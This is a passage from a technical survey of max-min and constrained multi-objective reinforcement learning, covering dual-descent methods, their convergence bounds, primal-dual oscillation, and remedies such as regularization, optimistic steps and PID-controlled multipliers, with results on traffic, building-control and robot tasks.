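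Training each copy for only one step probably introduces a larger error. All 20 copies use the main network's target values, so their targets differ only in the immediate reward, whereas the true dual function also includes the effect of the changed weights on every later reward. After a single step, the slope mostly reflects the rewards in the batch rather than the long-run returns. The proof that the regression works doesn't cover this shortcut. The shortcut may do little harm at a road junction, because a road with long waits at a typical step also has a low return, but it is riskier when rewards are rare or arrive late.

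### Results in a maze, at a junction and in a wildlife model

Park and colleagues (2024) compared their method with a deep Q-network trained on the average reward and with their min-based version of GGF-DQN. The table gives the lowest expected return in three tasks.

| Task | Dual descent | Average reward | Min-based Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Four-road junction | −1455 | −2397 | −1837 |
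| Species conservation | 27 | 4 | 22 |

In Four-Room, the single item of the first type was near one exit and the three items of the second type were together near another. Dual descent collected an average of 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, close to the maximum of 1 and 3. Averaging collected 0.76 and 2.56, and the min-based learner 0.64 and 0.60. The min-based learner does poorly because the smaller of its two predictions stays at zero until it has collected both types.

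The maze is a weak test of the max-min objective, though. Collecting all four items is best for both returns, so a learner that averages the rewards has the same optimal policy. The advantage of dual descent must come from faster or more reliable learning. Part of that advantage may be due to exploration, since dual descent sampled actions from a softmax policy while the baselines took uniformly random actions with a declining probability.

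At the junction, the returns do conflict. Four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west, and the controller chooses among four signal phases every 30 seconds. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west, compared with 0.25 each under averaging. The standard deviation of the four returns fell from 937 under averaging to 175. The min-based learner achieved higher returns than averaging on the busy roads but lower returns on the quiet ones.

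Park and colleagues (2024) also turned off weight learning at the junction and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The gap between the busy and quiet roads widened until the results resembled those of averaging, so the improvement there comes from the weights, not from soft Q-learning. Using more copies narrowed the gap, and they concluded that about 20 were necessary.

Fairness can reduce total return, as it did in the species task. The agent manages sea otters and their prey, with one reward function for each population. Averaging produced returns of 4 and 87, for a total of 91, while dual descent produced 27 and 38, for a total of 65.

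### The exact gradient, with limits on other returns

Park, Nam and colleagues no longer need the copies, because they use the exact gradient, which is the return vector of the regularized best policy. They also add M further returns that must stay above thresholds c_1 to c_M. With H(π) for the expected discounted sum of the policy's entropies, the problem is to

maximize min over k ≤ K of V_k(π) + τH(π), subject to V_{K+l}(π) ≥ c_l for l = 1, …, M.

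Each threshold c_l has a multiplier λ_l ≥ 0. For fixed weights and multipliers, the learner solves an ordinary regularized problem with the reward Σ_k w_k r_k + Σ_l λ_l r_{K+l}. The outer loop minimizes the best regularized return minus Σ_l λ_l c_l over the weights and multipliers. The gradient is V_k for the weight w_k and V_{K+l} − c_l for the multiplier λ_l, so a multiplier rises when its return is below the threshold and falls when its return is above it. The learner then projects the weights back onto the simplex and sets any negative multiplier to zero.

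In a large state space, a separate network with K + M outputs estimates these returns. Park, Nam and colleagues call it a gradient network, but it does the same job as a critic with several outputs, since the gradient at each state satisfies the ordinary equation for evaluating a policy:

∇U(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) ∇U(s') ]

Here r(s,a) is the vector of all K + M rewards. The network shares its lower layers with the policy network and learns from stored transitions. Each target is scaled by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it.

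### How fast the weights converge

For the tabular version, Park, Nam and colleagues prove that the weights converge geometrically, up to an error caused by the inner loop. Let z_t be the list of all weights and multipliers after t steps, and z* the optimal list. Suppose the inner loop always stops with every action value within ε of its correct value. With a step size of 1/L,

‖z_t − z*‖ ≤ (1 − m/L)^t ‖z_0 − z*‖ + Cε/m,

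where C = √|S| · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · √(Σ_i R_i²) and |S| is the number of states. L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes, and m is the smallest curvature of the dual function in any direction. The first term is the initial error, which shrinks by the same factor at every step. The second doesn't shrink with t, however long the algorithm runs.

The factor √|S| in C would make the bound useless when there are very many states. It can be avoided because the gradient error is an average over starting states, so it can't exceed the largest error at any one of them.

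The other detail makes the bound too optimistic. The policy depends on the action values divided by τ, so C should contain a factor of 1/τ, but the published theorem omits it. In the one-step running example with equal weights and τ = 0.1, overestimating the value of a_1 by 0.01 and underestimating that of a_2 by the same amount raises the first return by about 0.15, whereas the inequality in the proof allows a change of at most 0.03.

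### Why less entropy requires smaller steps

The curvature of the dual function shows where L comes from. Park, Nam and colleagues derive its matrix of second derivatives:

(1/τ) Σ_s d(s) Cov_s

Here d(s) is the discounted frequency of visits to s, and Cov_s is the covariance matrix of the K + M action values in s when the policy chooses the action. If w_k rises by a small amount δ, the action values under the weighted reward change by δQ_k(s,a), and the log-odds between actions change by δ/τ times the differences in Q_k. When τ is small, a tiny change in the weights therefore greatly changes the policy and its returns, as in the one-step example.

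A gradient that changes this fast is only reliable over a short distance, so the step size has to shrink in proportion to τ. With four returns, rewards no larger than 1, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.05, the bound on L is 80 million, and the theoretical step size 1/L is about 10^-8. Park, Nam and colleagues started with a step size of 10^-6 in their building experiment, which has the same γ and τ but larger rewards. A larger step can still work because the bound covers the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

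### What the spanning assumption rules out

Geometric convergence requires m to be greater than zero, which means that the dual function has no flat direction. Each action in a state has a vector of K + M action values. To ensure that m is greater than zero, Park, Nam and colleagues assume that the policy visits at least one state where these vectors span all K + M dimensions after the policy's average vector is subtracted from each.

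Two identical reward functions would violate the assumption. Moving weight from one to the other changes nothing, so the optimal weights aren't unique and the algorithm can't converge to a particular pair. A return that no action affects causes a similar problem.

The assumption also fails when there are too few actions. The centered vectors average to zero under the policy, so the vectors for n actions span at most n − 1 dimensions. The 16-lane junction has four signal phases but 17 returns, counting emissions, so the assumption can't hold there.

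However, the assumption is stronger than necessary. If the running example had only a_1 and a_2, both centered vectors would lie along the direction (1, −1), and the assumption would fail. The only flat direction would be (1, 1), in which both weights grow together. Weights that sum to one can't move that way, so the optimum would still be unique. The curvature formula also sums contributions from all visited states, so even with four phases, the dual function of the 16-lane junction could be curved in every direction if different lanes are congested at different times.

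A second theorem covers the case without the assumption, but it is weaker. It applies to the average of the weights and multipliers over t steps, and it bounds how far the dual objective there lies above its minimum:

gap ≤ (L/(2t)) ( ‖z_0 − z*‖ + (2C/L) Σ_i ε_i )²

Here ε_i is the inner-loop error in round i. If these errors have a finite sum, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If they are all the same size, the bound eventually grows with t, so the inner loop has to become more accurate from round to round. Under the spanning assumption, a fixed accuracy is enough to reach a fixed error.

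### Error against entropy in small problems

Park, Nam and colleagues tested the tabular algorithm on random constrained problems small enough for linear programming to find the exact optimum. In some problems the states form two alternating groups, and in others they form successive levels. With τ = 0.03, the value the algorithm reached differed from the optimum by 0.004. The error rose to 0.325 when they switched off the multipliers, 0.657 when they switched off the weights, and 1.008 when they switched off both.

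| Entropy coefficient τ | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the optimal value | 0.061 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.021 |

At τ = 0.1, most of the error probably comes from the entropy bonus, which pulls the policy away from the optimum. Park, Nam and colleagues suggest that the errors at the smallest coefficients occur because the weights converge more slowly and the algorithm stops after 3,000 steps.

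Two other causes are plausible. The only weight step size listed is 0.001, which may be too large when τ is tiny. The inner loop also stops once no action value changes by more than 0.0001, which with γ = 0.8 can leave errors of up to 0.0004 in those values. With τ = 0.001, errors of that size in opposite directions could shift the probabilities of two equally good actions from 50% each to 69% and 31%.

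### Building temperature, locomotion and 16-lane traffic

The three larger tasks combine a max-min objective with one limit each:

- **Building:** The controller heats and cools 23 zones. The three returns measure comfort on the bottom, middle and top floors, and the limit applies to power consumption.
- **MoAnt:** A simulated four-legged robot has one return for speed in each of two directions, with friction slowing it in one of them. The limit applies to the effort of its movements.
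- **Traffic:** Each of the 16 lanes has its own return, the negative of its total waiting time. The limit applies to carbon dioxide emissions.

The table gives means over five runs, with the lowest return after the cost in each task. "Perturbed copies" is the 2024 method. ARAM, by Byeon and colleagues, is a max-min method that updates the policy and the weights together, without an inner loop. Neither method accounts for the limits.

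| Method | Building: power (limit 180) | Lowest return | MoAnt: effort (limit 50) | Lowest return | Traffic: emissions (limit 70,000) | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 227.8 | 433.9 | 146.5 | 48.2 | 82,698 | −27,523 |
| Average reward | 203.7 | 641.5 | 275.3 | 98.8 | 77,757 | −20,434 |
| Average reward with limit | 171.4 | 620.9 | 47.8 | 83.0 | 67,887 | −27,830 |
| Max-min with limit | 178.7 | 639.8 | 28.3 | 92.2 | 69,147 | −25,229 |
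| Perturbed copies | 202.1 | 653.6 | 111.7 | 92.7 | 73,162 | −21,527 |
| ARAM | 276.9 | 664.3 | 620.7 | 101.3 | 88,748 | −19,700 |

Only the two methods with a limit satisfy it, and of these the max-min method has the higher minimum return in every task. The improvement is about 3% in the building task, 11% in the robot task and 9% in the traffic task. Park, Nam and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 3% improvement is.

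ARAM reaches the highest minimum in all three tasks, but it exceeds the power limit by 54% and the emissions limit by 27%, and it uses more than 12 times the permitted effort. It solves a different problem, so its results indicate how much the limits lower the achievable minimum and don't show that the constrained method learns badly.

The perturbed copies do worse than their earlier results suggest. For the robot and in traffic, averaging the rewards gave a higher minimum than the max-min method, which is designed to maximize that minimum. With 16 lanes, the regression estimates 17 coefficients from 20 points, so noise in the copies' values can easily distort the slope. In traffic, the averaging baseline also trains its policy with PPO instead of Q-learning, which may explain part of the difference.

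In the building tests, fixing the weights at equal values lowered the lowest return from 639.8 to 626.7 and left power consumption about the same, at 178.1. Removing the multiplier instead raised the lowest return to 653.5, but power consumption rose to 200.7, above the limit.

The entropy coefficient τ mattered more than either. The results above use τ = 0.05. With τ = 0.1, the controller used only 152.6 units of power and had a lowest return of 625.6. With τ = 0.01, it used 269.8 units, far over the limit, and had a lowest return of 563.6.

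The robot's results suggest that the multiplier had not settled at its best value. With a limit of 50, the robot used only 28.3 units of effort and had a lowest return of 92.2. When Park, Nam and colleagues tightened the limit to 40, it used 36.5 units and its lowest return was 92.9. The second policy also satisfies the limit of 50, so the first run missed a slightly better solution.

### What an unfinished inner loop costs

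An accurate inner loop gives the adversary a stable gradient, because the returns come from a policy optimized for the current weights. But the inner problem has to be solved very accurately, because near the best response, a change in the policy that barely affects the weighted return can change the separate returns a lot.

In the one-step running example with equal weights and τ = 0.1, a policy that plays a_1 60% of the time and a_2 40% falls short of the best regularized return by only about 0.002. But its two returns are 1.8 and 1.2, while those of the best response are both about 1.5. An inner loop that stops there gives the adversary a gradient that is wrong by 0.3 in each entry. The next step then moves weight to the second reward function, although the correct gradient would leave the weights almost unchanged.

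Lu and colleagues prove a general bound for constrained problems. If the inner loop stops with a shortfall of δ and each of K constraint rewards lies between 0 and 1, the error of the gradient is at most

√( 2Kδ / (τ(1 − γ)³) ).

Because of the square root, halving the gradient error requires cutting the shortfall to a quarter. With K = 4, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a gradient error of 0.1 requires a shortfall of about 10^-7. If each inner step multiplies the shortfall by γ, reducing it from 10 to that level takes about 170 steps for a single change of the weights. A good starting point reduces the number of steps, but a smaller τ or a longer horizon increases it.

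The deep learning versions fall far short of this standard. Park, Nam and colleagues train the critic for three gradient steps and update the policy once for each weight step, so the inner loop almost never finishes. Training still took 18.4 seconds per episode of the building task, compared with 48.6 for the perturbed copies and 1.7 for ARAM.

A short inner loop can sometimes work. Lu and colleagues show that in constrained problems, even one natural gradient step per multiplier update can be enough if the multipliers move slowly and the dual objective includes a quadratic penalty on them. With one policy step per weight step, dual descent becomes a primal-dual method.

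## Why the policy and the weights oscillate

A primal-dual method changes the policy and the weights a little in every round, without waiting for either to settle. In the running example they never settle, even when both are updated using exact returns.

### An outward spiral

Take the one-step form of the example with only a_1, which pays (3,0), and a_2, which pays (0,3). Let the policy play a_1 with probability 1/2 + x, and let the first reward function have weight 1/2 + y. The payoff is

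3(1/2 + x)(1/2 + y) + 3(1/2 − x)(1/2 − y) = 1.5 + 6xy,

and the saddle point is x = y = 0. The payoff's slope is 6y in x and 6x in y, so each player's step depends only on where the other player is. This causes the overshoot described earlier, because the adversary keeps moving its weight the same way until the policy has passed the midpoint.

If both players take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the new values are x + 6hy and y − 6hx. When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

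(x + 6hy)² + (y − 6hx)² = (1 + 36h²)(x² + y²)

The squared distance from the saddle point therefore grows in every round, by 9% when h = 0.05. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 0, the pair spirals outward and hits the boundary in round 38. It then keeps circling, taking about 22 rounds per circuit. Twice in each circuit, the policy plays a single action with certainty for three rounds, during which its lowest return is zero.

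Smaller steps only delay this. With h = 0.005, the squared distance grows by 0.09% a round, and the pair takes about 3,600 rounds to reach the boundary. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't help either, because every growth factor is still above one. Slowing only the adversary also fails, because with separate step sizes h_x and h_y, the quantity x²/h_x + y²/h_y still grows by the factor 1 + 36h_x h_y. A slow adversary also leaves a neglected return low for longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the corresponding point about constrained problems, where a multiplier that changes too slowly lets the policy violate the constraint.

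*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) does the same calculation for any payoff that is linear in each player's variables and has an invertible payoff matrix. Each singular value σ of the matrix gives a direction in which the squared distance is multiplied by 1 + h²σ² per round. In the example above, σ = 6.

With infinitely small steps, the policy and the weights would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the dynamics of constrained problems as an oscillator whose friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraints. The payoff 1.5 + 6xy is linear in x, so it has no curvature to supply friction. A finite step follows the tangent to the circle and ends slightly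 outside it. Regularization and optimistic updates both counter this by turning the step inward.

### What alternating steps and multiplicative weights change

Suppose the adversary waits for the learner's step and responds to the new policy. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove that such alternating steps conserve a slightly distorted squared distance. In the example, this is

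x² + y² + 6hxy,

and its level curves are closed ellipses for any h below 1/3. With h = 0.05 and the same starting point, the pair stays between 0.093 and 0.108 from the saddle point forever. The spiral is gone, but the pair gets no closer either. The probability of a_1 swings between about 0.4 and 0.6, and the lowest return drops to about 1.2 twice per circuit.

Multiplicative updates keep every probability above zero, so the policy and weights never reach the boundary, but they still drift toward it. The natural distance is now the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current policy and weights from the saddle point. This divergence is a convex function of the log-odds, and simultaneous steps move the log-odds along a tangent to its level curves, so the divergence increases with every step. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) recounts earlier proofs that these updates eventually fluctuate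 near the boundary even when the saddle point gives every action positive probability. Each cycle also takes longer near the boundary, because very small weights and probabilities recover slowly.

### Why the average can be right

Each player's step depends on the other player's position. With alternating steps, y changes by −6hx in every round, where x describes the new policy, so the total change in y after T rounds is −6h times the sum of the x values. Since y starts at zero and never moves more than about 0.101 from it, that sum is at most 0.101/(6h) in size, however long the run. For h = 0.05, the average of x is therefore at most 0.34/T in size. After 100 rounds, the average policy guarantees at least 1.49, although individual policies during the run guarantee as little as 1.2.

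The error of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/T, faster than the 1/√T rate from the general regret bound. Bailey and colleagues prove their result for players whose choices are unbounded. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) extends the rate to players who choose probabilities, provided that some saddle point gives every option positive probability. The full running example fails this condition because a_3 has probability zero at the saddle point. For such games, the paper proves the same rate only near the saddle point. In a decision process with several states, the payoff is linear in the visit frequencies but not in the policy, so neither result applies directly to policy gradients.

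Guarantees for averages and mixtures can also hide policies that oscillate or overshoot during training, an objection Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. In the example, a plot of the running average would approach 1.5 smoothly while the current policy kept oscillating.

### What a mixture policy costs

A mixture policy requires storing every policy, and the earlier bound for four reward functions requires about 6,900 rounds. At two bytes per parameter, a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so 6,900 versions would take up about 97 terabytes. Saving only every twentieth policy would reduce storage, but the alternating updates in the example complete a cycle in about 21 rounds, so consecutive saved policies would be at nearly the same point in the cycle. The policies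 saved from a short run could therefore mostly favor the same action.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the random draw of a policy. Lu and colleagues point out that in safety-critical uses, the drawn policy may badly violate a constraint. In the running example, this matters most in long episodes. A single draw at the start leaves one return at zero, whereas the effects of fresh coin tosses at every step partly cancel out.

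Drawing a new policy at every step does not always work, because it changes which states the agent visits. In the earlier two-state example, a mixture of "always right" and "always left" earns 1/2 if the agent draws a policy once per episode, but only 1/4 if it draws again in the second state.

Averaging the parameters doesn't help, as the one-parameter class showed earlier. Even two networks that compute the same function can have a useless average. Suppose a network has two hidden units, max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0), and outputs the first minus the second, which is z. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original parameters with the swapped ones sets every weight to zero, so the output is always zero.

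Practitioners usually deploy the final policy anyway. Li and colleagues note that this happens in safety training for language models, where convergence of the average implies little about the model that users get. One could instead save policies occasionally during training, evaluate them and deploy the one with the highest minimum value across the reward functions. This works in the two-action example because every circuit passes close to x = 0. With more actions and reward functions, the path may never pass close to a max-min policy.

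### A two-armed bandit

Lu and colleagues show the oscillation in a constrained problem with one state and two actions. The first action gives a main reward of 1, and the second gives a constraint reward of 1, whose average must be at least 0.7. The best policy therefore takes the first action with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. At the optimal multiplier of 1, both actions are equally good, so every policy is a best response, as in the max-min example.

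They ran an unregularized natural policy gradient method with a policy step of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and a multiplier step of 2/√1000, or about 0.063. Its policies kept oscillating over 1,000 rounds, as the spiral calculation predicts. Near the saddle point, these step sizes make the squared distance from it grow by about 1.8% a round, and each circuit takes roughly 46 rounds. The 22-fold difference between the two step sizes didn't prevent the oscillation.

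Lu and colleagues' single-step method settled with coefficients of 0.01 on both the policy entropy and the quadratic penalty on the multiplier. They report that its constraint violation and reward shortfall both converged to zero, though the penalty should leave a violation of about 0.01, because the multiplier stops moving when the second arm's probability is about 0.69. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regularization, because the step sizes also differ and the second method ends with 50 policy steps at a fixed multiplier.

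### Critics that lag and networks that forget

Function approximation adds delay. The spiral shows how harmful delay can be, since simultaneous steps differ from alternating ones only in that the adversary responds to a policy that is one update old. The squared distance grows faster when the adversary's information is older. With h = 0.01, it grows by 0.36% a round and doubles in 193 rounds if the information is one update old. If the information is five updates old, it grows by about 1.7% a round and doubles in about 40 rounds.

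A critic with K outputs doesn't become outdated when the weights change, but it still lags behind the policy because its targets move whenever the policy does, and in an unregularized game the policy never stops changing. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object to actor-critic methods in constrained problems for this reason, since a critic is useful only if the policy eventually becomes stationary. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that delayed cost estimates can make the multiplier respond late even when a quadratic penalty smooths its response.

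The policy can take a long time to respond to a change in the multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on their three-region monitoring problem. After about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps each, the multiplier for one region was large enough that staying there became optimal, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during the 8,000 rollouts in between, which made the next swing larger.

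Forgetting can cause part of such a delay. When a reward function has almost no weight, it barely affects the gradient, so updates for the other reward functions can overwrite the behavior that earns it. When the weight comes back, the network has to relearn that behavior. Meanwhile the adversary keeps adding weight to this reward function, so the others then have little weight for a long time.

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Abels, Roijers and colleagues studied this problem with weights that change for reasons outside the algorithm. In their Minecart task, an agent mines two ores and sells them at changing prices while trying to save fuel. They warn that a network may overfit to the current weights and forget earlier policies, and that a replay buffer fills with experience that suits only recent weights.

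The network takes the weights as an additional input and predicts a vector of action values. It trains on every sampled transition twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn from the past. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) calls the second update crucial to prevent forgetting. The method also keeps a separate buffer of episodes with very different returns, which helped every algorithm tested. Unlike the methods adapted from related problems, the network both adjusted quickly to sudden changes of weights and converged when the weights changed regularly. But the weights did not respond to the policy, so the experiments show how to reduce forgetting but not whether that would stop the oscillation.

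### Noise in the lowest return

At a saddle point where several returns tie for the lowest, noise determines which one the adversary ranks lowest. Suppose four returns are equal and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The lowest estimate is then about 1.03s too low on average, and each return is equally likely to produce it. With 16 returns, the bias is about 1.77s. Halving the bias takes four times as many episodes.

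Small true differences are also hard to detect. If one of the four returns is lower than the others by s, its estimate is the lowest only about 55% of the time. Byeon and colleagues note that without weight entropy, the adversary's best response puts all the weight on the worst return, so near a tie it jumps to a reward function chosen largely by chance. These choices even out over many rounds, so a slow learner in effect trains on nearly equal weights, while a fast learner follows each jump.

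Gradient updates turn the noise into small random pushes, which accumulate if there is no friction. Suppose the two players start exactly at the saddle point of the two-action example and alternate with h = 0.05, and the adversary estimates the returns from 25 plays per round. Each round shifts the weight by a random amount of about 0.03. After 100 rounds, the pair is typically about 0.3 from the saddle point, more than halfway to the boundary at 0.5.

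*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a stronger result for sampled multiplicative updates in games with a saddle point that gives every option positive probability. Once the players' strategies leave any closed region that does not touch the boundary, the expected number of rounds before they return to it is infinite, so they spend almost all their time near the boundary.

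### Using the oscillation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, whose policy takes the current multipliers as an input, use the switching between policies instead of suppressing it. Their method has two separate phases:

- **Training:** The learner samples states and multipliers and learns, with any standard method, a policy that maximizes the weighted reward for each set of multipliers. No adversary takes part, so this phase has no spiral.
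- **Deployment:** The policy stays fixed as a function of state and multipliers. After every T_0 steps, each multiplier rises if its reward fell short of the threshold during those steps, and falls if the reward exceeded it.

In the max-min example, the corresponding agent would alternate between a_1 and a_2, and both long-run average rewards would be 1.5 per step. There is no need to store thousands of policies, and the rewards balance within one long run instead of over a random draw. The policy also switches immediately because it has already learned what to do at the new multipliers. In the monitoring problem, it switched in the same rollout in which the multiplier crossed the critical value.

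For constrained problems, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average rewards meet every threshold with probability one. The expected average of the main reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the multiplier step and B bounds how far any single reward can be from its threshold. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a policy that strictly exceeds all thresholds, and unbiased estimates of the average rewards from each period. A variant allows biased estimates if the periods are long enough.

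The method was tested on an agent that moves in a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

With this method, training must produce a good policy for every set of multipliers that may come up, which is a larger problem than learning one policy, and the theorem assumes that training succeeds exactly. In deployment, the agent must be able to measure all the rewards and run long enough to make up shortfalls. The method suits a traffic controller that works all day at the same junction. It is less suitable for treating a patient once, or for a language model whose developer has reward scores only during training.

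Later methods put the running record into the state in other ways. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two of them. One is meant to satisfy the constraint in practically every run, so it gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has used up its allowance. The paper's own method adds a bounded amount to the reward, based on how the latest step changed the record. This makes it possible to bound both the regret and the total violation.

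### Telling oscillation from collapse

A low minimum late in training can also mean that the policy has collapsed onto one reward function and stays there however much weight the others receive. This can happen when the behavior the others reward has become so rare that the agent no longer collects the data to relearn it. Averaging the recent policies doesn't help then, because they all perform poorly on the same reward functions.

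All the weight can also correctly sit on one reward function, as in the Four-Room maze, where the first return is the lowest even under the best policy. Telling the three situations apart requires tracking all K returns and weights over time, not just the minimum return.

| Measurement | Oscillation | Collapse | Correct solution with one lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest return of the current policy | rises and falls | stays low | steady |
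| Lowest return after averaging each return over many rounds | close to the max-min value | as low as the current policy's | same as the current policy's |
| Weights | move in cycles | stay mostly on neglected reward functions | stay on the lowest return |
| Gain from training a new policy for the averaged weights | small | large | none |

The last row compares the new policy's weighted return with the lowest averaged return. Nan and colleagues use this difference, the duality gap, to measure how far a pair is from a saddle point. It takes the most computation of the four measurements, but it is the only one that distinguishes a collapse from a correct solution in which one return is lowest.

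Timing is an easier way to detect oscillation. Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on its costs, and the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. In the max-min problem, the weight on a reward function likewise peaks a quarter of a cycle after that function's return is lowest.

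Noise can imitate these patterns over short periods. If re-evaluating the same saved policy on new episodes changes which return is lowest, the ranking is uninformative. A slow oscillation can also look like a collapse, especially with multiplicative weights, whose circuits take longer near the boundary. The logarithms of the weights help distinguish the two. If the difference between two of them keeps changing by a constant amount per round, the adversary is still on its way back, and the run may be shorter than one circuit.

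## Regularized and optimistic updates that settle down

Adding a penalty that pulls both players toward equal probabilities and weights stops the outward spiral in the two-action game with payoff 1.5 + 6xy. So does having each player extrapolate from its last two gradients.

### A penalty on both players

Suppose each player pays for moving away from the middle, so that the payoff becomes

1.5 + 6xy − (c/2)x² + (c/2)y².

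The learner maximizes this and the adversary minimizes it. With simultaneous steps of size h, the new values are (1 − hc)x + 6hy and (1 − hc)y − 6hx. The cross terms cancel as before, and each round multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by

(1 − hc)² + 36h².

This is below one exactly when h < 2c/(36 + c²). With h = 0.05 and no penalty, the squared distance grew by 9% a round. Adding a penalty with c = 2 makes it shrink by 10% a round, and a pair that starts at x = 0.1 comes within 0.001 of the saddle point in 88 rounds. A weak penalty needs much smaller steps. For c = 0.2, h must stay below 0.011, and even the best step removes only about 0.1% of the squared distance per round.

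Penalizing only the learner is enough if the adversary moves slowly. The pair then contracts when the adversary's step is below c/36 and the learner's is below 2/c. Slowing the adversary did not help in the game without a penalty. It helps here because the penalty shrinks the policy's deviation by a fraction proportional to the learner's step, while the outward drift is proportional to the product of both steps, so a slow enough adversary makes the drift weaker than the penalty.

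### How the penalty shifts the solution

In this game, the updates still settle at the saddle point despite the penalty, because the game's symmetry happens to put the saddle point at the penalty's center. In the earlier game with rewards (3,0) and (0,1), the max-min policy plays the first action a quarter of the time, and the optimal weight on the first reward function is also a quarter. A penalty that pulls both toward one half makes the updates settle away from that saddle point.

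| Penalty c | Probability of the first action at rest | Lowest return | Largest possible shrinkage of the squared distance per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.737 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.676 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20% |

Cutting c from 2 to 0.2 removes more than nine tenths of the bias but makes convergence about 90 times slower.

The adversary's penalty causes all of the policy's bias in this game. If only the learner is penalized, the adversary keeps moving until the two returns are equal, so the policy ends at exactly one quarter and only the weights are wrong. If the adversary is penalized too, it stops while the returns still differ. With more actions, the learner's penalty also biases the policy, as the entropy bonus did when it made the policy play a_3. But a large penalty on the weights is the more direct threat to a max-min policy, because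 it lets the adversary stop at unequal returns.

### Extrapolating from two gradients

An optimistic step replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This is a guess at what the gradient will be after the step. In the game without a penalty, the updates are

x_{t+1} = x_t + 6h(2y_t − y_{t−1})
y_{t+1} = y_t − 6h(2x_t − x_{t−1}).

After the first few rounds, each round multiplies the squared distance by

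(1 + √(1 − 144h²))/2

for steps up to 1/12. At h = 0.05 this is 0.9, the same as with a penalty of c = 2, and the two paths even turn through the same angle per round. The optimistic path, however, ends at the true saddle point in asymmetric games too.

The optimistic updates diverge when the step size h is above about 0.096. Small steps gain very little. At h = 0.005, the squared distance shrinks by only 0.09% a round, the same rate at which it grew under plain updates. If the errors in successive gradient estimates are independent, the extrapolated gradient also has five times the variance of a single estimate, although the next step subtracts part of the same error.

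### Multipliers as controllers

A related remedy comes from control engineering. Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual multiplier update in constrained problems is integral control, in which the control signal is a running sum of past errors. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds a term proportional to the current error and a term for its rate of change. With the proportional term, the multiplier starts to fall as soon as the violation shrinks, rather than only after the violation ends.

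The two-action game shows how much this helps. Let the adversary's weight be its usual running sum minus 6kx, where k is the proportional gain, and leave the learner's update unchanged. Averaged over a circuit, each round then multiplies the squared distance by

1 − 36hk + 36h².

With k = 0, the pair spirals outward. With k = h, the factor per round is one, and the rule is the same as the alternating updates that kept the pair circling. Any k above h makes the pair contract, at least while the steps are small. For h = 0.05 and k = 0.1, the squared distance falls by 9% a round. An optimistic step contains a similar correction. The adversary's extrapolated step adds −6h(x_t − x_{t−1}) to the plain step, in response to the latest change in the policy.

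Stooke and colleagues' continuous-time analysis shows that the proportional term can only add friction, whatever the shape of the constraint. The older method of adding a squared-violation penalty to the objective has a similar effect, but it changes the policy's gradient and introduces a curvature term that can have the wrong sign. The derivative term responds to the violation's trend, but it also weakens the existing friction and may cause instability. The proportional and derivative terms are both zero when the updates come to rest on the constraint, so they don't bias the solution. Stooke and colleagues left a full analysis of the gains for later work.

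Evidence from large tasks favors PID control. Yu and colleagues compare it with the plain multiplier update, using PPO for both, on HASARD, a benchmark with six tasks at three levels of difficulty in which the agent sees only first-person images. PID control earned a higher mean reward in all 18 settings. It kept the mean cost within the budget in nine settings, while the plain update did so in three. With PID control, the mean cost never exceeded the budget by more than about 5%, but with the plain update it was nearly twice the budget in one setting.

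A method can keep the cost within its limit more often even if its multiplier is less steady. Yu and colleagues propose a method that uses a quadratic penalty to recompute the multiplier from each batch of episodes. In a test on a simulated four-legged robot, the multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update as under the plain method, but the cost was above its limit in only 7% of updates, compared with 39% for the plain method.

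### Regularized and optimistic methods for constrained problems

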